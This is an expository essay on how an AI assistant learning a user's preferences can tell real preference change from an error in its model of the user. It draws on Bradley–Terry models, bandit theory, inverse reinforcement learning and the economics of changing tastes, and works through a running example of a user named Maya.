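# Telling a Changed Person Apart from a Mistaken Model of That Person

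## What a failed prediction about a person can mean

An AI assistant that works for the same person over months builds a model of that person's preferences, such as how long an answer should be, which seat to book, and whether jokes are welcome. It uses the model to predict what the person will choose or approve next, and acts on the prediction. Sometimes the predictions start to fail, either because the person's preferences have changed or because the model was wrong from the start and the error has only now become visible. The same failures can fit both explanations, but each explanation calls for a different correction.

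Suppose an assistant can answer each question from a user, Maya, either briefly or in detail. Sometimes it shows her both versions and records which one she picks. She picked the brief answer in 16 of the first 20 recorded choices, but in only 3 of the last 10. Anything the assistant learned from the early choices predicts the late ones badly, and the tally alone isn't enough to tell why.

### How an assistant comes to hold a user model

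The assistant's *user model* is whatever it uses to predict what Maya will choose or approve. It can be a set of learned weights in a neural network, a page of written notes, or a profile with set fields. *STALE* (2026), a study of whether assistants notice that their memories are out of date, describes a user as a set of attributes, such as health, location and way of getting to work. The assistant never observes the current values of these attributes directly, but each message gives evidence about a few of them. The assistant's beliefs can become outdated without the user ever announcing a change.

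Maya's record consists of comparisons, the cleanest kind of evidence. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. The same system wrote both answers, one with access to the participant's personal memories and one without. The researchers trained a model to predict which answer a participant would pick.

Corrections are harder to interpret because people edit for many reasons. If Maya cuts three paragraphs from an email that the assistant drafted, the cut is evidence that she likes short emails, but she may have had another reason. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats such edits as a natural source of feedback for adapting a language model. But *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which works with edits to clinical documents, warns against taking every clinician's edit as a correct example to learn from.

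Assistants can also remember what users have said. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how this kind of memory developed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation, mostly on a strong cue such as a request to remember something. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that combines material from many past chats, so a preference can enter the user model without such a request. Some of these preferences are explicit ("I'm vegetarian"). Others are implicit; for example, a user who mentions living near San Francisco presumably wants local suggestions. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, keeps its memory as separate topics that the user can read and edit. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists communication preferences and working style among these topics.

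OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can report a remembered detail as "incorrect or outdated". Those terms match the two diagnoses, since an incorrect detail was never true of the person and an outdated one used to be.

### From a user model to a prediction

Written notes do not yield a probability by themselves; a language model reads them and writes an answer to suit. Recorded comparisons do yield one, usually by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

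P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) is a score, or *reward*, for how much the person likes option a. The logistic sigmoid σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of σ(0) = 0.5. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction.

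For Maya, let a be the brief answer and b the detailed one. She picked the brief answer in 16 of the first 20 choices, a rate of 0.8. A score difference of about 1.39 reproduces this rate, since 1/(1 + e^(−1.39)) ≈ 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The assistant should then expect about 8 brief picks in the next 10 choices, but she made only 3. Those ten choices alone would fit a difference of about −0.85, with the detailed answer ahead.

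The formula depends on several assumptions. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits a version of it to individual personas, states two: that some true set of weights lies behind the choices, and that once the options' scores are fixed, each answer is independent of the others. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out a third, that the process behind the choices is *stationary*, meaning that it does not change over time. The formula assumes this because r(a) does not include the date of a choice. Maya's last ten choices could violate these assumptions in several ways, or not at all.

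### The rival explanations

The most obvious explanation is *preference change*, meaning that the person now ranks the same options differently in the same circumstances and with the same information. If Maya's preference changed, she would now pick the detailed answer to a question for which she picked the brief one in the early weeks. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants whose users change, gives the example of a user who enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks, without ever restating the preference. It models the user as a hidden state that stays constant until a life event switches part of it. The assistant sees only the conversations, which can be consistent with several different sequences of hidden states.

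It is also hard to tell how long a change will last. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which analysed records of what people engaged with online, found that a sudden burst of interest may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event, or the beginning of a long-term interest. Ten choices could reflect any of these.

The opposite diagnosis is *model error*, meaning that the user model was already wrong about the person before its predictions visibly failed. Its two kinds behave very differently as data accumulate.

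*Parameter error* is model error that more data of the same kind would correct. Perhaps Maya has always preferred the brief answer about 60 per cent of the time, and the early record of 20 choices happened to overstate it. Someone with that steady rate would still pick the brief answer 16 or more times in 20 about 5 per cent of the time. A longer record would have brought the estimate closer to 60 per cent.

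*Misspecification* is model error that no amount of data corrects, because no setting of the model describes the person. Maya may want brief answers at work and long ones at home, while her user model can store only one score difference. She would then have a *context-dependent preference*, a stable preference whose content varies with the situation. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of what people want from AI research assistants, describes a real case. One participant asked for a report to open with concise definitions because they suited the intended audience, but later declined the same opening because the participant already knew the terms. The first report was for sharing, and the second was for the participant's own reading. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated misspecification in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Their artificial respondents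 decided by a small decision tree, but the learning program could represent only weighted sums of features. At best, the program settled on the closest weighted sum and kept making errors.

A misspecified model can predict well for a long time if the situations that expose its errors are rare. Those situations can become more common through *covariate shift*, a change in which situations occur while the person's response to each stays the same. Maya's recent questions, for example, may concern subjects on which she always wanted detail. Covariate shift would not harm a user model that was right about every situation, but it can reveal an error that the earlier mix of questions hid. Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, *concept drift*, for any change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and what it must predict. A preference change can cause concept drift, and so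 can a move from work to home that the model's inputs don't record. Drift detectors, programs that watch for such changes, do not by themselves distinguish these two causes.

Maya's *beliefs about the options* may have changed while her preferences stayed put. Say she has always wanted answers she can rely on, and used to find the long ones full of mistakes. After an upgrade she trusts them, so she picks them. Nothing about what she values has moved. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) constructs the pure case with two simulated people who have identical goals for a robot. One of them believes that the robot can move through walls, the other does not, and they make different choices when they compare the same routes. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found the effect in real people: priming participants to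 think differently about an AI agent's abilities significantly shifted the preferences they gave. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on people's judgments.)

People also learn about their own tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film viewer who explores a range of genres before deciding that thrillers are the best. The viewer's choices change, but in their model the underlying preference is fixed and the viewer is only discovering it. Maya may likewise have needed 20 brief answers to discover that they leave her with follow-up questions. Temptation can also make people's choices depart from their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. It points out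 that when false beliefs and temptations are possible, a handful of actions is often not enough to identify a single set of preferences.

*Choice noise* is variation in a person's answers to the same question that reflects no lasting change. Maya may have been in a hurry, or the two answers may have been about equally good and she clicked on one of them. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for noise. If the probability that she picks the brief answer is 0.8, she should pick the detailed answer one time in five even if she hasn't changed, and 7 or 9 brief picks in 10 would be as unremarkable as 8. Asking the same question again shows the noise directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten of its participants return after three days and judge the same pairs of answers with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74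 per cent where they had first called an answer "much" better and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly" better. The formula predicts that ordering, because a small difference in scores puts the probability near one half. The rate was similar in *Experience and rationality under risk*, an experiment on gambles, where subjects repeated their earlier choice 70.8 per cent of the time when the options were close to equal for them.

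Some noisy answers may have no preference behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place people's answers on a spectrum. *Non-attitudes*, at one end, are answers people give because someone asked. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. If Maya does not much care how long an answer is, her record contains no preference about length that the assistant could have got wrong.

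Finally, the words or choices may have been someone else's. Her brother may have borrowed her account for a week. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), a Netflix user who shared an account with a relative complained that the relative's preferences affected the recommendations. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) examined about 54,000 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each and identified 4,072, with high confidence, as used by more than one person. The paper also notes that recommendations for a shared account may suit none of its users. Pasted text can cause a similar problem. Maya might paste in a message from her manager that asks for "full detail, please", and the request might be saved in her profile as her own preference. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) traces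 such errors to memory that stores everything as plain text, which obscures where each item came from.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some don't produce a visible break. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment that flipped users' preferences partway through. The flip sharply increased error for users the system had predicted well, but made little difference for users it had predicted badly all along, because the errors were already there. Maya's record shows a break partly because the early predictions were good.

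### Why the diagnosis matters

Logicians drew the same distinction decades ago. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon separated two ways of changing a store of facts. An *update* records a change in the world, as when Joe gets a 5 per cent rise and his salary entry goes up. A *revision* adds new information about a world that has stayed the same. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, traced much of the difference to what the reasoner assumes before any evidence arrives. In revision, the reasoner starts out fully confident that the facts in question do not change, while in update, the reasoner explains every surprise by a recent change. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a reasoner who has recorded that a bird, Tweety, has a broken wing. When new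 evidence contradicts the record, either the wing has healed or it was never broken, and the reasoner generally cannot tell which from that evidence alone.

An assistant that leans too far towards either assumption makes a predictable mistake. Suppose that Maya still wants brief answers, but her brother made the last ten choices. An assistant that treats every surprise as a change deletes its correct note that she likes brevity and stops counting the first 20 choices. When Maya returns, she gets pages of detail and has to teach the assistant her preference again.

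Suppose instead that Maya has started a new job and now wants fuller answers. An assistant that takes her preferences as fixed pools all 30 choices, finds 19 brief picks, and puts her rate at 63 per cent. It keeps sending brief answers and treats the recent misses as noise. Son and colleagues describe the same failure in training language models, where methods that ignore change treat it as noise and give old judgments as much weight as new ones. If Maya keeps picking the brief answer 3 times in 10, brief picks will remain the majority of the pooled choices until about 20 more have been recorded.

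## What counts as a changed preference, and why choices alone cannot show it

Some economists have doubted that there is a fact about whether Maya changed or her assistant misread her. The best-known version of this doubt, which is more sensible than it sounds, holds that nobody's tastes ever change, so something else must explain why a person starts to choose differently.

### Tastes like the Rocky Mountains

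In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone. In their view, when behaviour changes, economists should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes that explains it. They admitted that nobody can prove this thesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it helps to explain.

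What makes the proposal workable is a distinction between the things people buy and the things they want. A household buys concert tickets, adds its own time and skill, and produces something that no shop sells, the appreciation of music. Its preferences concern these home-made products, or *commodities*. The amount of appreciation M depends on the time t that a person spends listening and on a stock of skill S, which past listening has built up:

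M = M(t, S)

A practised listener gets more appreciation from an hour at the opera than a beginner does. Each unit of appreciation therefore takes her less time, and she consumes more of it, just as she would eat more apples if they became cheaper. She still wants appreciation as much as before, relative to everything else. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use reduces the user's capacity to produce "euphoria", so the same amount of euphoria requires more heroin, and a user who won't settle for much less euphoria takes more and more of the drug. On this account, advertising changes what people believe a product will do for them, and people follow fashion because they have a constant desire for social distinction that last year's coat no longer satisfies.

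The account predicts, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good should reduce addicts' consumption only a little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one should reduce it a lot. It also guards against saying "her tastes changed" whenever a prediction fails, a move that can explain any behaviour. Stigler and Becker complain of the "endless degrees of freedom" that tastes provide. An assistant that logged a preference change after every surprise would have the same problem, because no surprise could count as evidence that its model of Maya had been wrong.

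### Tastes, beliefs and what comes to mind

If Maya picks long answers only because she has come to trust them, philosophers call her preference for them *derived*, because it follows from her beliefs and her desire for reliable answers. A *fundamental* preference does not rest on any other. Philosophers agree that derived preferences change, but they disagree about whether fundamental ones do.

Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compared three models of how people revise their preferences. In the strictest, only new information can change a preference. A looser model also lets the person's prior beliefs shift, and the loosest, *generalised conditioning*, lets her fundamental desires change as well. To the charge that explanations based on changing tastes are ad hoc, Bradley replies that keeping tastes constant may require assuming changes in hidden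 beliefs that are no less ad hoc and no better constrained by evidence. In the heroin example, the constant-tastes explanation relies on a stock of euphoric capital that nobody has measured, whereas there are good physical reasons to expect that a drug acting on the brain can change what a person wants.

Information can also change a fundamental preference. News of a friend's death may stop Maya wanting to go to parties for a year, even though it tells her nothing new about them. So if an assistant finds that she learned something just before her behaviour changed, it can't conclude that only her beliefs changed.

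Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, instead locate the change in which properties of an option matter to a person. An option has many properties, but only some, the *motivationally salient* ones, move a person at any one time. In their example, someone chooses between cakes that may be sweet or unsweet, healthy or unhealthy. While only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet, unhealthy cake to the healthy, unsweet one. If health becomes salient and sweetness stops being salient, she prefers the healthy one, even though she has learned nothing new about the cakes. Both rankings come from the same *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties and stays fixed while the set of salient properties varies. *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011) argues more generally that models in which people only learn facts miss changes that come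 from experience.

This idea is useful for assistants because salience can shift from one conversation to the next, but it has limits. The weighing relation itself looks very much like a preference ranking, so a defender of constant tastes could accept the whole model and say that the weighing relation is the constant taste. And if Maya's weighing relation ranks every evening with opera below every evening without it, no shift of attention will make her prefer opera. People do sometimes come to like things they used to hate. For Maya to do so, her weighing relation would have to change, and the model doesn't explain how it could.

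Other answers have no earlier preference behind them. On a view most closely associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic, people often *construct* a preference when somebody asks for one. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people would choose the safer of two gambles and then put a higher selling price on the riskier one. The question of which gamble they "really" preferred may have no answer until one settles how to ask it. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference change through choice*, joke that a choice between cake and death is one of the few cases left where economists can safely assume stable preferences. If Maya decides how long an answer she wants afresh each time, two different answers from her are not evidence that her preference changed. Her user model may still be wrong, but its mistake is to treat her answers as reports of a lasting preference.

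Strict *revealed preference theory* identifies a preference with a pattern of choice, so Maya's move from 8 brief picks in 10 to 3 in 10 is by definition a change of preference. Beck argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that recent philosophical defences of the theory fail. An assistant has a more practical reason to avoid it. The account would show the same pattern of choice if Maya's brother had made the last ten picks.

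### An allergy, an ear for opera and a baby

Each "same" in the definition of preference change (same options, same circumstances, same information) needs some care, as three ordinary cases show.

Maya used to order satay, but she has developed a peanut allergy and now avoids it. Whether her preference has changed depends on whether the options are dishes or the results of eating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture, so what she values is the result. Satay used to give Maya a good supper, and now it would also give her a dangerous allergic reaction. Her preference among results may be the same as before, but her circumstances, which include her body, have changed. If she had instead been mildly allergic since childhood and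 only just learned it from a test, the change would be in her beliefs. In either case, the assistant should stop suggesting satay and keep the rest of its information about her taste in food.

Redescribing options has no natural stopping point. If they are split finely enough ("opera before I was forty", "opera after"), no preference ever changes, because nobody meets the same option twice. A rough test is to ask whether the old choice would return if the old circumstances and information did. Maya would order satay again if her allergy were cured, so her preference has stayed the same. Dietrich and List mention someone who, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food by whether it is healthy and no longer cares whether it tastes rich. If rich food still causes this person pain, the case is like Maya's. If the person has recovered completely and still doesn't care for rich food, something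 about them has changed.

Maya's taste for opera is harder to classify. Five years ago she found opera tedious, and now she books for the whole season. Unlike the film viewer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, who finds out by sampling that thrillers had suited him best all along, Maya had already sampled opera and disliked it. Stigler and Becker took their music example from the economist Alfred Marshall, who thought that hearing good music strengthens the taste for it. They would say that Maya has accumulated skill and that her tastes have not changed. The test can't settle this, since nobody can take away her trained ear to see what she would book without it. It is probably more useful to count the ear as part of Maya rather than her circumstances, and so to call this a changed preference, but her ticket purchases are consistent with either interpretation.

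Becoming a parent mixes everything together. Maya has less time and money, which is a change in circumstances. She knows things about small children that she didn't know before. Different properties have become salient; when she looks at cars she thinks about safety, where she used to think about acceleration. And she may care about some things, the child above all, in a way that no list of facts would have produced in her beforehand. Her restaurant bookings will show an abrupt break at the birth, and all four causes can contribute to it. Suppose the child's grandparents take over for a weekend. If Maya goes straight back to late dinners in noisy places, her circumstances explain most of the break. If she has a free evening and still prefers to stay in, they explain less. (Which Maya an assistant ought to serve, the earlier one or the later, is a separate question.)

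Each of these verdicts depends on what the person would do if some condition were restored. A log of past choices can show this only if the condition happened to be restored during the period the log covers.

### One process, two descriptions

Even with the philosophy set aside, whether a process changes over time is less well defined than it looks. The standard setting is a *bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Researchers usually call a bandit *non-stationary* if the probability distribution of an option's rewards changes over time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) showed that this definition gives contradictory answers about a very small example.

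One of two options succeeds with probability 0.8 in every round. The other has a hidden success rate, which a fair coin sets to either 0 (certain failure) or 1 (certain success) before each round. This rate changes from one round to the next half of the time, so the option seems about as unstable as an option can be.

A version of this option whose success rate stays at 0.5 forever would also succeed with probability one half in every round, whatever happened earlier. Any particular record of ten rounds has probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, under both versions, and no amount of data would let a learner tell them apart. They are one process under two descriptions, yet the usual definition calls it changing under one and unchanging under the other. The problem is general, because any process can be described as having, in each round, a reward distribution that was certain to produce the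 outcome that occurred. Under that description, almost every process changes constantly.

To apply the example to a person, suppose Maya wakes up each day with a firm view on how long answers should be, but the view varies randomly from day to day. Or suppose she never cares and clicks on either version at random. If the assistant records one choice a day, the two Mayas leave the same kind of record, although on any given day one of them minds getting the wrong length and the other doesn't. Two choices on the same morning would help tell them apart, because the Maya with a firm view would choose the same length both times, while the indifferent one would do so only half the time.

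This confusion affects both how learners are judged and how they behave. Someone who could see the hidden rate would average 0.9 successes a round by taking the erratic option when its rate is 1 and the steady one otherwise. No real learner can do better than 0.8. A common measure, *dynamic regret*, still counts the missing 0.1 against every learner, which amounts to penalizing it for failing to predict coin tosses. Learners can make the same mistake themselves. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) describe a game with two coins. The first pays a dollar 99 per cent of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, but 99 per cent of the time somebody swaps it for a fresh one before the next toss. Thompson sampling, a widely used algorithm, keeps testing the second coin even though the coin it learns about has usually gone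 by the next toss. As a result, it earns at most 75 cents a round when it could have earned 99.

Liu and colleagues repair the definition by classifying a bandit according to what a learner can observe. A bandit is stationary if, for any list of options to try, such as A, A, B, the chances of each possible list of results are the same whichever rounds the learner uses for those tries. Otherwise it is non-stationary. This definition doesn't refer to hidden rates, so the erratic option counts as stationary however one describes it.

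A sequence is *exchangeable* if shuffling it leaves its probability unchanged. Maya made 30 choices, 19 of them brief and 11 detailed. If the dates carry no information, any order of those choices is as probable as any other, and the chance that 16 or more of the brief ones fall in the first 20 is about 1.2 per cent. So her record doesn't look much like a shuffled sequence, although the figure overstates the evidence a little, because somebody chose where to divide the record after seeing it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence behaves as if some fixed but unknown rate lay behind it, so exchangeability is a reasonable definition of "nothing is changing".

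By contrast, another option's hidden rate usually persists, with only a 10 per cent chance of being reset by a coin toss before each round. If this option has just succeeded, it succeeds again with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. It produces long runs of successes and failures, which shuffling would break up. Under the repaired definition, this option is non-stationary, as it should be. Min and Russo (2023) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* that the vocabulary can mislead here. Probability theorists call a process stationary if its statistical behaviour looks the same from any starting date, and the persistent option is stationary in that sense.

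Full exchangeability is slightly too strict a requirement for stationarity. Suppose Maya sees one version of each answer and says whether she liked it. On odd days her verdicts on the two versions would have been independent, and on even days they would have been the same. Shuffling the days would change the joint distribution of the full table of verdicts, so the table is not exchangeable. But the assistant sees only her verdict on the version it sent, so it could never detect the alternation. Liu and colleagues count such a process as stationary. They prove that a bandit is stationary exactly when some exchangeable bandit would give every possible learner the same experience as the original.

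Rewards can change without changing how the options rank. Min and Russo simulated two options whose payoffs rose and fell sharply together, while each also changed slowly on its own. Over 1,000 periods, the better option changed only five times. The learning algorithms' performance depended on the slow changes and hardly at all on the shared ones. Similarly, Maya may rate everything poorly during a bad month and still prefer brief answers.

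The repair shows whether the process the learner observes has changed, but not whether the person has. Maya's record won't look randomly ordered if she has changed, if her brother used the account, or if her questions moved to other subjects. And if her firm view varies at random from day to day, her record will look randomly ordered even though her view keeps changing.

### Many rewards for one pattern of behaviour

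So far we have considered each choice separately. Many choices also affect what comes next, and then even perfect knowledge of how someone behaves does not determine what she wants. If an agent walks from A to B, for example, it may like B or dislike A. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer from behaviour the rewards that would make it sensible. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies the version in which the rewards may change over time.

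Their agent moves between states over a fixed number of steps. Its *policy* π_t(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s at step t. The better an action is, counting its later consequences, the more often the agent takes it, according to an exponential rule. For two options without later consequences, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. Their Lemma 1, which comes from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, starts from any policy that gives every action some chance. Choose any function ν_t(s) whatever, provided that it is zero once the last step is over. The policy is then optimal for the reward

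r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the states the action may lead to, and γ is a discount on the future. The function ν_t(s) turns out to be the value of being in state s at step t, counting everything from then on. Since we can choose this function freely, infinitely many time-varying rewards explain the same time-varying behaviour. The rewards are therefore not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one explanation, because the lemma already assumes that the exact policy is known.

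Maya's last ten choices, taken alone, favor the detailed answer by about 0.85. Suppose that a detailed answer leaves her better informed tomorrow, and set γ to 1. If being better informed is worth nothing to her, she now likes detailed answers more than brief ones by 0.85, and her taste has reversed. If it is worth 2.24, her liking for the detailed answer itself is 0.85 − 2.24 = −1.39, the same preference for brevity that fitted her first 20 choices. She might, for example, have an exam coming up and read the long answers without enjoying them any more than before. Both accounts give the same probability to every choice she made.

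Behaviour can also change while the reward stays constant. Someone on holiday may start a long novel on the first day and pick up only magazines on the last, even though her taste in reading has not changed.

Shehab and colleagues get round the problem by adding an assumption, namely that rewards mostly stay constant and switch rarely. Among all the reward sequences that explain the policy, they look for the one with the fewest switches. Problems of this type are usually hard to solve exactly. Here an algorithm that works backwards through the record does it efficiently:

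1. Start at the end of the record, where no future remains and its value is therefore zero.
2. Pick an earlier starting point and check whether a single constant reward could explain everything from there to the end. This comes down to whether a set of linear equations has a solution.
3. Find the earliest starting point that passes. Each check halves the range that is left: after a pass, try an earlier point; after a failure, a later one.
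4. Mark that point as a switch, store the constant reward for the stretch after it, and work out the value of being in each state at the moment of the switch.
5. Treat the switch as the new end of the record, with those values in place of zero, and repeat until a stretch reaches back to the beginning.

In an idealised case, Maya picks the brief answer with a known probability of 0.8 for choices 1 to 20 and 0.3 for choices 21 to 30, and her choices have no later consequences. A constant reward then means a constant probability. The algorithm tests stretches that end at choice 30. One starting at choice 30 passes, and one starting at 15 fails because it includes both probabilities. The algorithm then tries starting at 22 (pass), 18 (fail), 20 (fail) and 21 (pass), and marks a switch at 21. One constant reward explains the remaining 20 choices, so the algorithm finds a single switch.

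Taking the longest possible stretch each time never adds an unnecessary switch. A constant reward that explains a stretch also explains every part of it, so leaving less of the record to explain never requires more switches. The values passed back from the later stretch don't change this, because adjusting the constant reward can absorb any difference in them. As a side effect, when several dates for a switch would work equally well, the algorithm always picks the earliest.

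A real learner has to estimate the policy from a finite number of observations, so Shehab and colleagues accept any reward that fits within a margin of error. They tested the method on a simulated agent whose reward switched five times in 50 steps on a five-by-five grid. The method found all five switches with 8 million recorded runs, an average of 3.5 with 1 million, and an average of 1.1 with 200,000. It never reported more switches than there were, so when data are short it errs towards reporting no change.

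An assistant never has enough data to meet this standard. At the paper's confidence level of 99.99 per cent, the margin of error would be about 0.50 either way on Maya's early rate of 0.8 and about 0.70 on her late rate of 0.3. Any steady rate above roughly 0.3 fits both blocks, so the method, which looks for the fewest switches, would find none in her record. A lower confidence level would narrow the margins and might lead the method to report a switch, so the number it finds depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with Maya.

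### The fewest changes or the smallest

Economists face the same problem with shopping data, and they have tried a different rule. Suppose tobacco costs £2 a unit and food £1 in one year, and a household buys 4 units of tobacco and 2 of food for £10. The next year, tobacco costs £1 and food £2, and the household buys 2 units of tobacco and 5 of food for £12. In the first year the second basket would have cost £9, so the household seems to prefer the first. In the second year the first basket would have cost £8, so the household seems to prefer the second. No stable preference that always favours having more can explain both purchases.

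Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, ask how large a change in taste is needed to remove such contradictions. They let the appeal of one good, tobacco, change from period to period and hold preferences among all other goods fixed. A loss of appeal works like a tax that only this household faces. If the household behaved in the second year as though tobacco carried a tax of just over £2 a unit, its old basket would have cost more than the new one, and there would be no contradiction.

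Their method then finds the taste shifts, measured from the first period, that have the smallest sum of squares. They applied it to tobacco consumption in Britain since 1980 and found that tastes shifted further away from tobacco among more educated groups. They say they expected a shift partly because people were becoming more aware of the harm that smoking does. Some of what they measure as taste would therefore count as a change of belief under the stricter definition, and we cannot tell how much from purchases alone.

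They also prove that as long as the household buys a different amount of tobacco in every period, changes in its taste for tobacco alone can explain any record of prices and purchases. Shopping data can refute the claim that tastes were stable, but under this condition they cannot refute the claim that tastes changed. Conversely, Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which someone whose tastes do change will follow a plan that an unchanging set of preferences describes just as well.

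The two rules can favour different explanations of the same record. Counting switches penalises a single enormous change less than two slight ones. Adding up squares penalises large departures more heavily, so one period at a distance of 4 from the original tastes adds a penalty of 16, while four periods at a distance of 1 add a total of 4. If Maya took a new job in March, counting switches suits her case better. If she has been warming to longer answers a little each week, counting switches must either split that gradual change into steps or, within its margins of error, miss it. The data do not determine which rule to use. In their second experiment, Shehab and colleagues let the reward drift gradually and replaced the fewest-switches assumption with one about how many features the reward depends on.

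Shehab and colleagues justify preferring few switches by appealing to Occam's razor and to the fact that steadier rewards are easier to interpret. Longer stretches between switches also provide more data for each estimate, which makes it harder to mistake noise for a change. The best reason is probably that people make plans that depend on wanting tomorrow roughly what they want today. Someone whose fundamental preferences changed every week would find it hard to keep a job or a friendship. This supports expecting change to be rare, but enough evidence should be able to overturn that expectation, which a Bayesian comparison would express as a probability. Stigler and Becker, by contrast, in effect set the number of switches at zero and tried to explain all apparent changes in preference in other ways.

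The assumption misleads most when the model lacks something that matters to the person. The method assumes that people choose by its exponential rule, and if they don't, it may count their departures from the rule as switches. It also depends on which states the model contains. To show why rewards might vary, Shehab and colleagues describe an agent that explores, gets thirsty, goes to the water and then heads home, and they represent this as a reward that switches. Yet an agent that wants water whenever it is thirsty has a constant preference. If thirst were among the model's states, the switch to wanting water would disappear. Or suppose that Maya wants brief answers at work and long ones at home, and that her 30 choices happen to alternate between the two places. A model without her location needs up to 29 switches to explain them, and an assistant that relied on it would conclude that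 her preferences keep changing. If each entry also recorded "work" or "home", a single constant reward would explain all 30 choices.

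## How a model of a person can be wrong from the start

A user model that leaves out "work" and "home" is wrong about Maya from the start, even if it predicts her well for a while. A model can also be wrong in other ways, and four of them are worth separating because they need different repairs and some are much harder to notice than others.

### Four errors

The simplest kind of error is parameter error, where the model's weights are wrong because there is too little data. If a person picks the brief option 16 times in 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a steady rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. With 160 picks in 200, it would narrow to about 74 to 85 per cent.

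More data does not help when the model lacks a feature that the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that moves a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its objective could weigh only how efficiently the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table, and how far the cup stays from a laptop. Some people who guided the arm wanted to keep the coffee away from their clothes, a preference that no weighting of those three features can express.

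A model can also have all the right features but the wrong *behavioural model*, which is researchers' term for an account of how preferences produce choices. Suppose Maya took an aisle seat on her last six flights because the window seats had sold out, and her assistant recorded that she likes aisle seats. The assistant was wrong about which seats she could choose from. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues in which this kind of mistake sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred preferences. They also point out that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although behavioural scientists have long had evidence against both assumptions.

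Finally, the assistant may have learned a true preference and applied it too widely. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who wants to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, after an earlier disagreement, but to embrace computational ones when writing with Dr. Park. An assistant that has only seen the work with Dr. Chen will wrongly favor classical methods in a paper with Dr. Park. The assistant should keep the stored preference, which is true, and attach a condition to it. This error could also be called a missing feature, since the model has no place for the collaborator's name.

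### Right for months, then wrong

Suppose Maya has always wanted sources she can check, and for the first few months the brief answers happened to include them more often than the detailed ones. Her user model records only the length of the answers she picks, so it represents her as preferring brief ones, and it predicts her choices well. Then an upgrade makes sources more common in the detailed answers, and she starts picking those. Her preference hasn't changed, and the model was wrong about it from the start.

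Bobu and colleagues produced this kind of error in a small laboratory experiment. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm while keeping the cup it held away from their bodies. From the arm's starting position, some of the natural paths also avoided a laptop. Given one of those paths, the program inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop. A robot with that objective could behave acceptably until somebody moved the laptop.

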